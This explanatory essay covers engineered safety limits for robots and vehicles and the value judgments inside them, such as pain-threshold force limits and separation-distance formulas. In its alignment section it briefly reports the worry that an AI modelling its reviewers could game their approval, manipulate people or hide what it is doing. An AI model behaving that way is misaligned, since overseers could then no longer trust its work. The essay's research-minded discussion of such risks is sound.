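# Physical safety limits in robots and self-driving vehicles, and the value judgments built into them

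## How safety envelopes work, and the dispute about what they show

A safety envelope is a set of physical states or actions that a machine must stay within whatever its task, such as a top speed, a maximum force, a minimum distance from people or a region on a map. Engineers use these envelopes to keep industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones from hurting people. One of the simplest is the light curtain, a row of beams across the opening of a factory robot's work area. The trade article *Safety Light Curtains and Robotic Work Cells* explains that the robot arm stops when someone entering the area breaks a beam. The curtain protects anyone who walks in, but it contains no information about people, so a falling box would also stop the arm.

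People who work on AI safety disagree about what devices like this show. One view is that if a machine can be safe around people without understanding what they want, much more capable AI might be too. Another is that this understanding may be built into the machine, through decisions that engineers and committees made at design time and recorded as a distance or a speed. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "safe", which engineers use in a narrower sense than most people do.

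### What engineers mean by "safe"

Drafters of international safety standards share a rulebook, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51. ISO and IEC, two worldwide federations of national standards bodies, confirmed the 2014 text in July 2025. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a robot arm swinging a heavy part. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed, how often the dangerous event happens and whether people can get out of the way. A light curtain lowers the probability by keeping the arm from swinging while somebody is within reach, but it doesn't change the weight of the part or the strength of the arm.

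Guide 51 also sets the order in which designers must try to reduce risk. They start with inherently safe design, which means changing the machine itself, for instance by fitting a weaker motor. Where that cannot reasonably do enough, they add guards and protective devices, such as fences and light curtains. Information for users, such as warnings and instructions, comes last. The order reflects how likely each measure is to fail. A property of the machine itself is likely to go on working, whereas even good guards break down or people get round them, and users may ignore the manual.

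The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes an accident of this sort. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a photobeam while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signaled the robot to resume its programmed path, and the arm struck the worker. The sensor had correctly detected a clear beam, but the beam could be clear while someone was still in the work area.

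No measure removes all risk, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable. ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Cost effectiveness and technical feasibility may also help determine the level. Committees should review it when better protection becomes affordable. ISO/IEC also advise against using "safe" as an adjective, because readers take it as a promise that nothing can go wrong. For example, they prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

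Carmakers have a parallel set of definitions in ISO 26262, the standard on failures of safety-related systems in road vehicles. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain how these definitions build on one another. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, and a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Harm covers only physical injury to people, whereas Guide 51 also counts damage to property and the environment, so the two sets of drafters had already disagreed about what matters before any engineer picked a number.

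### The safe set and the filter

Control engineers write an envelope down as a set. Let x stand for the state of the machine, meaning everything they need to predict its motion, such as its position and speed. They then look for a function h that is zero or positive in the safe states and negative elsewhere:

S = { x : h(x) ≥ 0 }

From every state in S, the machine must also have an available sequence of commands that keeps it in S permanently. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control invariance.

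Without that property the envelope would be useless, because a machine can be in no trouble now and past saving a moment later. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, work this through for a vehicle heading straight at a wall. Picture a cart at distance d from the wall, moving toward it at speed v, with brakes that can slow it by at most 1 metre per second every second. Stopping takes v²/2 metres, so the cart is safe as long as v²/2 is no more than d. That gives

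h = 2d − v²

The cart may travel at up to 4 metres per second when it is 8 metres from the wall. At 5 metres per second, h is 16 − 25 = −9, and a collision is certain even though the cart has not yet hit the wall. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state in which the cart has not hit the wall, from the smaller safe set, which contains only the states from which it can always avoid hitting it. In their example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is still in the constraint set but outside the safe set.

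Nagumo's theorem makes it possible to prove that a set is control invariant without simulating every possible future. If h is smooth, it is enough to show that at each point on the edge of the set, where h = 0, some command stops h from falling. For the approaching cart, h changes at the rate −2v(1 + u), where u is the acceleration toward the wall and lies between −1 and 1. Under full braking u is −1 and the rate is zero, so a cart on the edge of the safe set stays on the edge and comes to rest exactly at the wall. With any gentler braking from the edge, h becomes negative.

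A safety filter enforces the envelope while the machine runs. It sits between the controller, which pursues the task, and the motors. Wang and colleagues divide it into a monitor, which tests whether the proposed command would keep the machine in the safe set, a fallback policy that does keep it there, and a rule for stepping in. The bluntest rule switches to the fallback, say full brakes, whenever a command fails the test. This leaves the controller alone for as long as possible but can make the motion jerky. A smoother rule picks, from all the safe commands, the one closest to what the controller asked for:

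choose u to minimise (u − u_desired)², subject to u keeping x in S

*Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026) gives a numerical example of this for a simpler object, whose speed can be changed instantly. The wall stands at 1 metre. The controller aims for a point behind it, at 0 metres, and the designers want the object to stay at 3 metres or beyond. At position x, the controller requests an approach speed of 0.5x, and the filter allows at most 3(x − 3). At 10 metres, the controller requests 5 metres per second and the limit is 21, so the filter leaves the command unchanged. The requested speed equals the limit at 3.6 metres, and any closer the filter reduces it. At 3.2 metres, the controller requests 1.6 metres per second but the filter allows only 0.6. The object keeps slowing as it approaches the 3-metre line and does not cross it.

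The calculation takes the 3-metre line as an input and gives a way to keep to it, but does not show why the line should be at 3 metres. Moon and colleagues call such sets "user-defined", and Wang and colleagues say the constraint set encodes specifications that "the designer wants".

The calculation also doesn't depend on how the controller arrived at its command. The controller may be a person, ten lines of code or a neural network that nobody fully understands. A proof that the filter's output always keeps the machine in S covers every possible input, and therefore every controller, so engineers can check the filter even when they cannot check the controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the check gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they swap in a new one. Checking the controller directly is harder. Commercial aviation defines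 an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion flight hours, and learned controllers are often too complex for rigorous guarantees.

The proof holds only if its assumptions do. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, lists what a filter needs in practice: up-to-date estimates of the machine's state with justified error bounds, a correction that is physically possible, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. If a wet floor halves the cart's braking, the formula still gives h = 0 at 8 metres and 4 metres per second, just inside the safe set, but the cart now needs 16 metres to stop. Moon and colleagues assume that disturbances and component failures do push real systems out of their safe sets, so they add a second, failsafe boundary behind the first.

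### Three meanings of "value-free"

Someone who calls a filter like this value-free could be making any of three claims, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

The most modest claim is that the machine makes no value judgments while it operates. This is plainly true of the cart's filter, which compares a number with zero, and of the light curtain, which registers a beam.

A separate claim is that the machine contains no human model at runtime, meaning no representation of what people want, believe or will do. A car that predicts where a pedestrian will step next has a human model, though it may not represent what the pedestrian cares about. A system can also respond to a person's preferences without a model of the person. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighter jets, which takes over when the aircraft is about to fly into the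 ground. In May 2016 it rescued a student pilot who had passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, pulling the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Pilots can set the system to a normal mode or to one with thinner margins for low flying, so their appetite for risk enters at runtime through a switch.

Some designers deliberately leave out models of people. *Safety with Agency* (2025) presents a filter for assisted race driving that avoids any explicit model of the driver's intentions. Leaving out such models can be a drawback where machines mix with people. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) observe that engineers without good models of human behaviour have traditionally assumed worst-case behaviour from everyone, which often makes machines overcautious even in ordinary encounters.

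Guide 51 and ISO 26262 both explicitly tie acceptable risk to society's values, which counts against the most ambitious claim, that no value judgment went into the limit at design time. The F-16 system shows how such a judgment gets built into a machine. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds and dive angles, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and then rated their anxiety and the timing of the recovery. The designers used the results to set a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If the system intervenes with less time than that to spare, the intervention does not count as a nuisance. They also ranked their requirements: first do no harm, then do not interfere with the pilot, then prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order, though it looks odd for a collision-avoidance system, proved critical to the system's acceptance. The aircraft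 applies the threshold without reassessing it. "Precompiled value judgment" is a convenient name for a decision of this kind, which people make in advance and store as a number, map or rule.

The value judgment is arguably small, since stopping distances come from physics, hardly anyone disputes that machines should not hit people, and the pilots' comfort only adjusted a margin. Koopman and Widen give a reason to think it is often larger. They imagine automated driving that halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. Many people would call that result unacceptable even though fewer people die. Koopman and Widen propose treating safety as meeting a set of constraints, including legal and ethical ones, with a cap on total risk as only one of them.

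### Why alignment researchers care

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Because human values are hard to write down, much of the field's work has systems learn them indirectly, from people's stated preferences, behaviour or approval. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) asked the field to put more effort into safety methods that don't rely on such learning. They were concerned with artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of what people can. They distinguished what people would want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge results, such as giving approval after a quick look. A human model captures the procedures, and a system can satisfy these procedures without delivering what people want on reflection.

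Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument concerns independent audits. Suppose a city uses an AI system to design its transit network. The engineers first try it on invented cities, and the designs look sensible and are well argued. If the system has learned about transport and nothing about its reviewers, a design that looks good probably is good. If it has also learned what reviewers approve of, it may have worked partly on making the design look good, so their approval is weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies old exam papers instead of the subject, where the higher the mark, the less it reveals about what the student knows. They concede that leaving out human models does not entirely remove the problem, since engineers who keep rejecting and repairing flawed systems will also, over time, select for ones whose flaws they miss. But that pressure acts less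 often than training does, and they expect it to be weaker.

The other argument is that programmers may introduce bugs even when they are implementing a correct theory of safe AI. A system that mistakenly pursues an abstract goal without limit, such as solving puzzles, would be dangerous. A system with a detailed model of human values could be worse if a sign error made it count bad outcomes as good. A good model of human psychology would also help a faulty system manipulate people or hide what it is doing, and outsiders could put pressure on a system that cares about human values by threatening what people value. Kumar and Garrabrant added two more speculative worries, that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer and that it might start to pursue its own aims. They did not consider any of these arguments decisive and listed serious difficulties with avoiding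 human models, starting with how to make a system useful without them.

These dangers barely apply to a light curtain, because an inspector's preferences don't affect how long a robot takes to stop. OSHA advises employers to keep checking how well a robot stops and whether its safety distances are still appropriate.

### Two readings of the engineering record

On one reading, the record is encouraging for the programme that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted. Machines strong enough to kill people work near them every day, and the devices that prevent those deaths rely on geometry and timing. The guarantee covers controllers that nobody can inspect, and *Physical AI* notes that a separate enforcement mechanism can constrain even a general-purpose policy (a controller for many different tasks). Someone who reads the record this way can admit that committees chose the numbers and still be encouraged,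 because the choice was small, people made it openly, and the machine never has to make it again.

The opposing reading emphasizes that choice. People made the value judgments beforehand, and they could do so because the settings were narrow. Under Guide 51, a designer identifies the likely users, the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, and then works through the hazards in turn. For open-ended AI, which takes on tasks and settings its designers never listed, such a list has no obvious starting point. *Physical AI* itself limits its point about general-purpose policies to "a narrower validated safety scope". Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. The chatbot suggests taking a bowl, which seems harmless until the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. They want to build filters for such situations, but they grant that such constraints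 are hard to specify exhaustively by hand, and they expect the filters to need better models of people than control engineers have had so far.

The mix of measurement and choice in a given limit affects which reading looks stronger. A braking distance is almost entirely a matter of measurement. The force limits for robots that touch people draw on measured pain thresholds, but someone still had to decide that pain was the right cutoff. Even a limit that is mostly choice doesn't necessarily settle the dispute against constraints, if people can make the choice once and apply it in many places. If they have to choose again for every new setting, they won't be able to keep up with a machine that keeps entering new ones.

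## How hard a collaborative robot may touch a person

A light curtain protects people by stopping the robot before they can reach it. Over the past two decades manufacturers have also sold collaborative robots, or cobots, which are light arms with rounded edges that share a workspace with people and usually have no fence around them. A worker who reaches for a part may bump into the arm, so the engineers who install it use a method called power and force limiting, which lets the robot touch people but caps the force and pressure of any contact. They cannot derive that cap from mechanics alone, because someone has to find out how much force and pressure a hand or a chest can take and then decide how much of that to allow.

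### Clamping, impact, pressure and force

The limits cover two situations, which Matthias Umbreit, an engineer who sits on robot standards committees, describes in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The robot can clamp a hand or another body part so that the person cannot pull away, or it can hit someone who is free to move. Standards writers call the first quasi-static contact and the second transient contact. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) explains that ISO treats a contact of less than half a second as an impact and allows at least twice as much force and pressure for it as for clamping, because tissue tolerates brief loads better.

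Each situation has a force limit and a pressure limit. A padded robot arm and the edge of a metal part can push equally hard, but the edge hurts more because the same force falls on a smaller area. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, combine the two limits into one rule, where A is the contact area:

permitted force = the smaller of (pressure limit × A) and the force limit

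For an impact on the breastbone, the proposed limits are 90 newtons per square centimetre of pressure and 110 newtons of force. (A newton is roughly the weight of a small apple.) If the pressure is even, an edge with an area of half a square centimetre may press with up to 45 newtons. The permitted force rises with the contact area until it reaches 110 newtons at about 1.2 square centimetres, and stays the same for larger areas.

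The limits also depend on where the robot makes contact. Researchers have measured 29 points on the body, from the forehead to the calf. The robot usually cannot detect which of them it is about to hit, so the engineers who install it work that out beforehand by listing the ways its path could cross a worker's body. They then run the robot at its real speed against a measuring device whose spring matches the stiffness of the relevant body part.

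### From the 2016 specification to the 2025 standard

German accident insurers started the work on these numbers. Their national association, DGUV, says on its page *Medical/biomechanical requirements* that its research institute first searched the medical literature and injury databases for usable values and issued them as recommendations. ISO then published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots, in 2016. Its pressure limits for clamping came from pain tests at the University of Mainz. Most of the other limits still came from the literature, and Behrens and Pliske describe most of the list as provisional because nobody had a complete, verified set when the committee published.

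In February 2025, ISO moved most of the specification into ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications (ISO, 2025). Zanella and colleagues report that the committee moved the methods and limits for contact unchanged into Annex M. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new documents in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and found that power and force limiting is now a normative requirement, which anyone who claims to follow the standard must meet. Annex M, however, is informative, meaning that it offers guidance. A contents list from DIN, the German standards body, shows that the limits were already informative in the specification.

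The European Commission listed the standard under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, so regulators in Europe now presume that a manufacturer who follows it meets the safety requirements it covers. ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the Slovak edition, describes the standard as one voluntary way to comply and bases this presumption on the normative clauses.

ISO also stopped using the term "collaborative robot" in the standard. A gentle arm can hold a dangerous object, so the committee now says that only the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the program, can be made collaborative. It illustrates this by comparing a small, hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues. Zanella and colleagues welcome the change because they worry that buyers assume cobots are safe by design and then skimp on other protection.

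### Pressing people until it hurts

DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* summarises tests that the Mainz researchers finished in 2014. They pressed a small square plunger against 100 healthy adults, steadily raising the force until pressure turned into pain. At the jaw muscle, a tenth of them reported pain at 9 newtons or less, half at 15 or less, and nine tenths at 26 or less. The pad of the index finger was much less sensitive, with a median of 58 newtons.

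The researchers took 12,047 measurements and counted 16 small bruises, on ten of the people tested. DGUV concluded that pain thresholds are a safe limit for clamping healthy people at the points tested, but that the results do not readily apply to sick people. It gave the data to ISO and left the committee to decide how to use them.

A second group, at the Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg, tried to replace the provisional values. Between 2015 and 2019 it tested 112 adults and collected about 29,000 results. For clamping, an operator turned a hand crank that pushed a rod against the body. When the pressure became slightly painful, the subject moved a hand-held switch that made the rod spring back. For impacts, the researchers used a pendulum weighing between about 6 and 16 kilograms. They released it from a low position, caught it after it struck, and repeated this from slightly higher each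 time until the subject said "stop". Because the threshold lay between the last two blows, they used the midpoint.

Subjects wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense their muscles before the blow. Doctors screened out anyone whose health might put them at risk or distort the results. They also set the order of the tests, starting with the arms and legs and moving to the head and trunk only after it was clear that pain came well before injury. They ruled out testing the neck muscle because nerves that control vital functions run close to it and a subject might faint and fall. Behrens and Pliske therefore estimated the neck's limits by adding about a tenth to the jaw's limits, a ratio they took from the force measurements in Mainz.

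Eleven of the 112 people served as a control group and repeated the Mainz clamping test with the same type of apparatus. Their pressure results differed widely from the Mainz results. At the jaw muscle, for example, the control group's figure was 30 newtons per square centimetre, while the Mainz figure used in ISO/TS 15066 was 110. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports a third set of measurements, from 90 men tested at 15 points in South Korea. The table gives the third quartile of the thresholds in each study, which ISO uses as its limit.

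| Clamping pressure, N/cm² | Mainz (ISO/TS 15066) | Fraunhofer control group | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | 124 |
| Jaw muscle | 110 | 30 | not tested |
| Abdominal muscle | 140 | 40 | 91 |
| Arm nerve | 180 | 70 | 78 |
| Palm | 260 | 70 | 119 |
| Thigh muscle | 250 | 80 | 94 |
| Calf muscle | 210 | 80 | 99 |

The studies roughly agree on the forehead, where skin lies close over bone. They differ on soft tissue, where the Korean results are mostly closer to Fraunhofer's, even though Park and colleagues tested only men, who tend to have higher thresholds. Eleven people is a small sample compared with a hundred, but another comparison also casts doubt on the Mainz pressures. When Behrens and Pliske compared the total force at which people felt pain, the gap between the two German studies became much smaller. The subjects seem to have felt pain at similar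 forces, which suggests that the pressures differed because of how the teams measured or processed them.

The Mainz figures for the jaw also look odd on their own. The face of the plunger was 14 millimetres square, so 15 newtons spread evenly over it comes to less than 8 newtons per square centimetre. The reported median peak pressure was 66 newtons per square centimetre, more than eight times as high. Pressure normally concentrates somewhat at the edges, but soft muscle tends to even out the load. Behrens and Pliske say they do not believe the Mainz pressure limits represent people's actual pain thresholds, and they urged standards committees to adopt the Fraunhofer figures instead. DGUV says the committees will take those results into account at the next revision. The 2025 edition, published more than five years after Behrens and Pliske's report, still has the old limits.

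The Mainz data also have another use. ISO 10218-1:2025, the companion standard for robot manufacturers, creates a category of weak robots, Class I, whose safety functions may be less reliable than those of other robots. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) lists the conditions as at most 10 kilograms of moving parts, a speed of at most 250 millimetres per second and a force of at most 50 newtons. It says that the force limit refers to the Mainz study and is below the pain limit for every area studied there. This is hard to reconcile with DGUV's summary, in which nine out of ten subjects felt pain at the jaw by 26 newtons. The pressure calculation has a similar weakness. Over the half square centimetre used in the test method, 50 newtons is 100 newtons per square centimetre, which is just under the lowest Mainz limit but more than three times the Fraunhofer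 figure for the jaw.

### Turning a force into a speed

A robot's controller can limit its speed more easily than the force of a collision that has not happened yet. Zanella and colleagues show how engineers get from one to the other. They picture the robot as a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part as a mass m_H at rest, and the tissue between them as a spring of stiffness k. On contact the spring slows the robot and pushes the body part along, until both move at the same speed. At that moment the tissue is at its most compressed and the force is at its peak. Momentum is conserved, which fixes the shared speed, and the kinetic energy that has gone missing is now in the spring:

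½ μ v² = F² / 2k, with μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. Solving for v gives the fastest permitted approach:

v = F / √(μk)

In this example, the robot has an effective mass of 10 kilograms. ISO/TS 15066 allows an impact force of 280 newtons on either the hand or the chest. It assigns the hand an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and the chest 40. Inmotion's *ISO/TS 15066 Body Region Force and Pressure Limits*, a reference page by a seller of measuring equipment, lists a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre for the hand and 25 for the chest.

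For the hand, μ is 0.57 kilograms and √(μk) is about 206, so the robot may approach at 1.36 metres per second. For the chest, μ is 8 kilograms and √(μk) is about 447, so the limit falls to 0.63 metres per second. The chest has the lower limit because, although it is softer than the hand, it is much heavier. It stays more or less where it is and absorbs the energy, whereas a free hand is light enough for the robot to knock aside.

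The hand loses this advantage if there is a table behind it, because it can't move away. The reduced mass becomes the robot's full 10 kilograms, and the lower limit for clamping, 140 newtons, applies. The same formula then gives 0.16 metres per second, about an eighth of the earlier speed, without counting any further push from the motors. The robot and the hand are the same as before, so setting the lower speed depends on an engineer noticing the table.

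Behrens and Pliske propose a limit of 110 newtons for an impact on the breastbone, which would lower the permitted speed for the chest from 0.63 to 0.25 metres per second. A half-metre movement would then take 2 seconds instead of 0.8. Part of the difference comes from the limit for clamping the chest, which is 140 newtons in the ISO standard and only 90 in Behrens and Pliske's proposal. The rest comes from the allowance for short contacts. ISO doubles the clamping limit, but at the breastbone the Fraunhofer subjects tolerated only about a fifth more force in an impact than in clamping. At the fingers they tolerated well over twice as much, so doubling fits better there.

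All these speeds come from a simplified model of the body. Real tissue stiffens as it compresses and absorbs some of the energy, but the model treats it as a perfect spring. The model gives each part of the body only a mass, a stiffness and a limit, all fixed at design time.

### Is the limit a measured fact?

These limits are based on measurements of the load at which people feel pain, and setting them also required value judgments. The force measurements from the two German studies broadly agree, and anyone with the apparatus and an ethics committee's approval can repeat them. But they give a range of thresholds for a particular group of people. To set a single limit, someone had to decide which effect on the body should count, how many people the limit should protect from it, and whose bodies to measure.

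Pain was one of several possible bases for the limits. Park and colleagues give three reasons for choosing it over injury: nobody had accurate data on the loads that cause mild injuries, collecting such data would be ethically difficult, and pain sets in first, so a limit based on pain should also prevent injury. These reasons are sensible, but DGUV describes basing the permitted strain on either pain or the first swelling or small bruise, depending on the risk of collision. KAN (2014), the German commission for occupational safety and standards, considered adding a new severity class, S0, for the tolerable effects of a collision, because the existing classes began with reversible injury.

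Others think the committee was too cautious. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, argue that limits at the onset of pain may reduce productivity too much. They hoped to find less restrictive limits by pressing 40 men in their twenties to the most pain they could bear. The Fraunhofer researchers have also asked whether pain is too strict a criterion. They estimate that bruising or swelling begins at around three times the load at which pain begins, though few studies have measured it. Because the permitted speed is proportional to the force, switching the criterion from pain to bruising would roughly triple the permitted speed.

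Researchers have to define "the onset of pain" before they can measure it, and two studies defined it differently. The Mainz team looked for the lowest pressure that people perceived as painful. Park and colleagues used a pain score of 4 to 5 out of 10, which they told subjects was half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. Those instructions may have somewhat raised the thresholds they measured.

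The percentile is the least obvious of the choices. ISO sets its limit at the third quartile of the pain thresholds, so three out of four people in the study already felt pain at that level. Someone who hears that a robot stays within the pain limits would probably assume that most people would feel no pain. For an impact on the abdomen, Behrens and Pliske found a median threshold of 51 newtons and a lowest value of 19, and they propose a limit of 80. A committee could reasonably accept slight pain in a collision that should rarely happen, but that is a decision about tolerable risk and can't be derived from pain measurements alone.

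The limits also depend on which people they are based on. In Mainz, 57 of the 100 subjects were men and 40 were metal workers, and both groups had higher thresholds than the rest. DGUV's information sheet *Mechanische Beanspruchungsgrenzen des Menschen (Schmerzschwellen)* (2015) calls the group representative. The Fraunhofer researchers found no difference between industrial workers and others, but men and women differed at more than half of the body points. When the researchers later recalculated their limits, they assumed a workforce that is 70 percent male. On the curve they fitted to impacts on the breastbone, the third quartile would be about 77 newtons for an all-female workforce and about 133 for an all-male one.

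The next table uses the same physics in every row to show how these decisions change the 10-kilogram robot's permitted speed toward a person's chest.

| Basis of the limit | Force (N) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/TS 15066, kept in 2025 | 280 | 0.63 |
| Fraunhofer proposal: pain, third quartile | 110 | 0.25 |
| The same for an all-female workforce | 77 | 0.17 |
| Pain for only one person in ten | 42 | 0.09 |
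| Onset of bruising, at three times the proposal | 330 | 0.74 |

The last four rows all start from Fraunhofer's work, and the fastest speed among them is about eight times the slowest. The last two are rough, because one comes from a low percentile of a curve fitted to 20 people and the other relies on thin evidence about bruising. Still, the gap between them is much wider than any plausible error in the force sensors, so objective pain measurements do not make the limit itself objective.

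Still, the limits are not arbitrary. A committee could set them to leave nine in ten workers free of pain, but the robot would have to move very slowly, and anyone can calculate how slowly in advance. Once the committee has chosen the limits, engineers can apply them to any arm whose effective mass they know, whatever it is assembling. One set of decisions can therefore be reused widely, which favours the more encouraging reading of the engineering record. Extending the limits beyond robots has gone less smoothly. ISO (2025) drafted a technical report on contact limits for machinery in general, but it was still unpublished after going back to the committee in early 2026.

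### Whose bodies count

ISO 10218 covers workplaces that keep the public out and admit only "working adults". The pain studies match this fairly well, since the Fraunhofer team rejected volunteers past working age and both German teams tested healthy people. The data include no children, hospital patients or people with brittle bones. Children are protected by being kept out of the factory, because the robot's cap is the same for everyone and would let it hit a child as hard as it may hit a welder.

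Age might matter even among workers. In the Korean study, men under 30 had lower thresholds than older men at every point, by up to about a third, but the Mainz team found that age made little difference. ISO says that manufacturers, system integrators, safety authorities, employers and employees, including trade unions, could take part in drafting the standard. People whom the standard excludes from the workplace had less reason to take part.

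Robotic lawn mowers can hit hedgehogs, which no such committee has considered. In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Rasmussen and colleagues (2021) drove 18 models into dead hedgehogs of various sizes. Every model had to touch a hedgehog to detect it, and none detected dependent young weighing less than 200 grams. Some mowers badly damaged the carcasses, but others consistently did no harm, so a mower can work without injuring hedgehogs. In 2024 the team tested 19 models, again found both harmful and harmless ones, and designed a standard safety test for manufacturers.

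Some cities have chosen a simpler limit. Cologne has banned robotic mowers from running between dusk and dawn, because hedgehogs are active mainly at night. A timer can enforce the ban, so the mower doesn't need to recognise a hedgehog. City officials still had to decide that protecting hedgehogs was worth stopping owners from running their mowers at night.

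## How far a person must be from a moving machine

Most factories keep people out of a robot's reach while it moves, so they don't have to decide how hard it may hit someone. A fence can keep people out, and its gate usually has an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when the gate opens. Where workers often have to reach in, a sensor such as a light curtain or a laser scanner can replace part of the fence. A laser scanner sweeps a beam across an area and detects people by the light they reflect.

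A sensor can't hold a person back, so it has to be far enough from the hazard for the machine to stop before the person gets there. Engineers calculate that distance using ISO 13855, *Safety of machinery*, whose current edition is from 2024.

### The minimum-distance rule

Until 2024 the basic rule was

S = K·T + C

A leaflet by the International Social Security Association (ISSA, 2020) defines the terms. S is the minimum distance between the sensor and the danger zone, and K is the speed at which a person's body or hand approaches. T is the total time the sensor and machine need to react and stop. C is an allowance for how far someone can reach past the sensor before it reacts.

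Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by a maker of safety equipment, gives the speed K as 2,000 millimetres per second for hands and arms and 1,600 for walking. If the higher speed gives a distance of more than 500 millimetres, engineers may recalculate with the lower one, but the distance must then be at least 500 millimetres. In all cases, it must be at least 100 millimetres.

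Suppose a robot takes 0.3 seconds to stop and its light curtain detects anything at least 30 millimetres thick. For fine curtains like this, Datalogic's *Photoelectric Devices for Safety* gives the allowance as 8 × (d − 14), where d is the thickness in millimetres, so the allowance, C, is 128 millimetres. At 2,000 millimetres per second, the distance is 600 + 128 = 728 millimetres. Because that is over 500 millimetres, the engineer may use 1,600 millimetres per second instead, which gives 480 + 128 = 608 millimetres. Someone walking through the curtain covers 480 millimetres before the robot stops, and the other 128 allow for a hand that slips between two beams before breaking one.

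ISO published the new edition on 21 November 2024, according to SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025), an interview by a sensor maker with its own standards expert. The committee kept both speeds but split up the allowance:

S = K·T + D_DS + Z

D_DS is how far a person can reach over, under or through the sensor's field. Z covers errors such as imprecise measurement and brakes that weaken with use. ISO also added a calculation for mobile machines, which includes the distance the machine travels before it stops.

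DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) applies the new formula to a camera mounted above a robot, again with a stopping time of 0.3 seconds. Z is 50 millimetres for uncertainty about the person's position, plus the size of the smallest object the camera detects reliably.

| Smallest object detected (mm) | Walking (mm) | Reach (mm) | Z (mm) | Total distance (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 480 | 388 | 105 | 973 |
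| 70 | 480 | 850 | 120 | 1,450 |
| 200 | 480 | 850 | 250 | 1,580 |

A camera that can detect a 55-millimetre object will detect an upper arm, so at most a forearm and hand can get past it undetected. A camera that can only detect objects of at least 70 millimetres may miss the whole arm. This 15-millimetre difference adds almost as much to the required distance as the entire distance the person walks.

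### Letting the distance vary

A light curtain stays in one place, so its distance has to suit the robot's longest stop. Speed and separation monitoring tracks the gap between robot and person and slows or stops the robot as the gap closes. Hartmann and colleagues report that the method is now in a normative annex of ISO 10218-2, unlike the contact force limits. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the formula from the earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066:

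S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped.
- S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake.
- S_s is how far it moves while braking.
- C is the reaching allowance, as before.
- Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot.

To use the formula, engineers need to turn most of these distances into speeds and times. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) writes it as

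S_p = v_h (T_r + v/a) + v T_r + v²/2a + C

Here v_h is the person's speed toward the robot, v is the robot's speed toward the person, T_r is the reaction time and a is the braking rate. C now includes the sensor's uncertainty. The next table uses a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, a total allowance of 0.2 metres and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second.

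| Robot speed (m/s) | Person moves (m) | Robot moves (m) | Allowance (m) | Required distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

A controller can also reverse the calculation and work out a maximum speed from the current distance, as in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025). In that paper, the robot may approach a person 0.6 metres away at up to about half a metre per second. Many factories use a coarser version. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a green area where the robot runs at full speed, a yellow one where it slows down and a red one where it stops.

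### The walking speed as a model of people

In every row of the table, the largest part of the distance comes from the person's assumed movement. The designers use a very simple model of human behaviour, in which anyone near the machine heads straight for the danger at 1.6 metres per second, whether they are actually hurrying toward it, standing with their back to it or walking away. This assumption is fixed at design time, and the machine never updates it.

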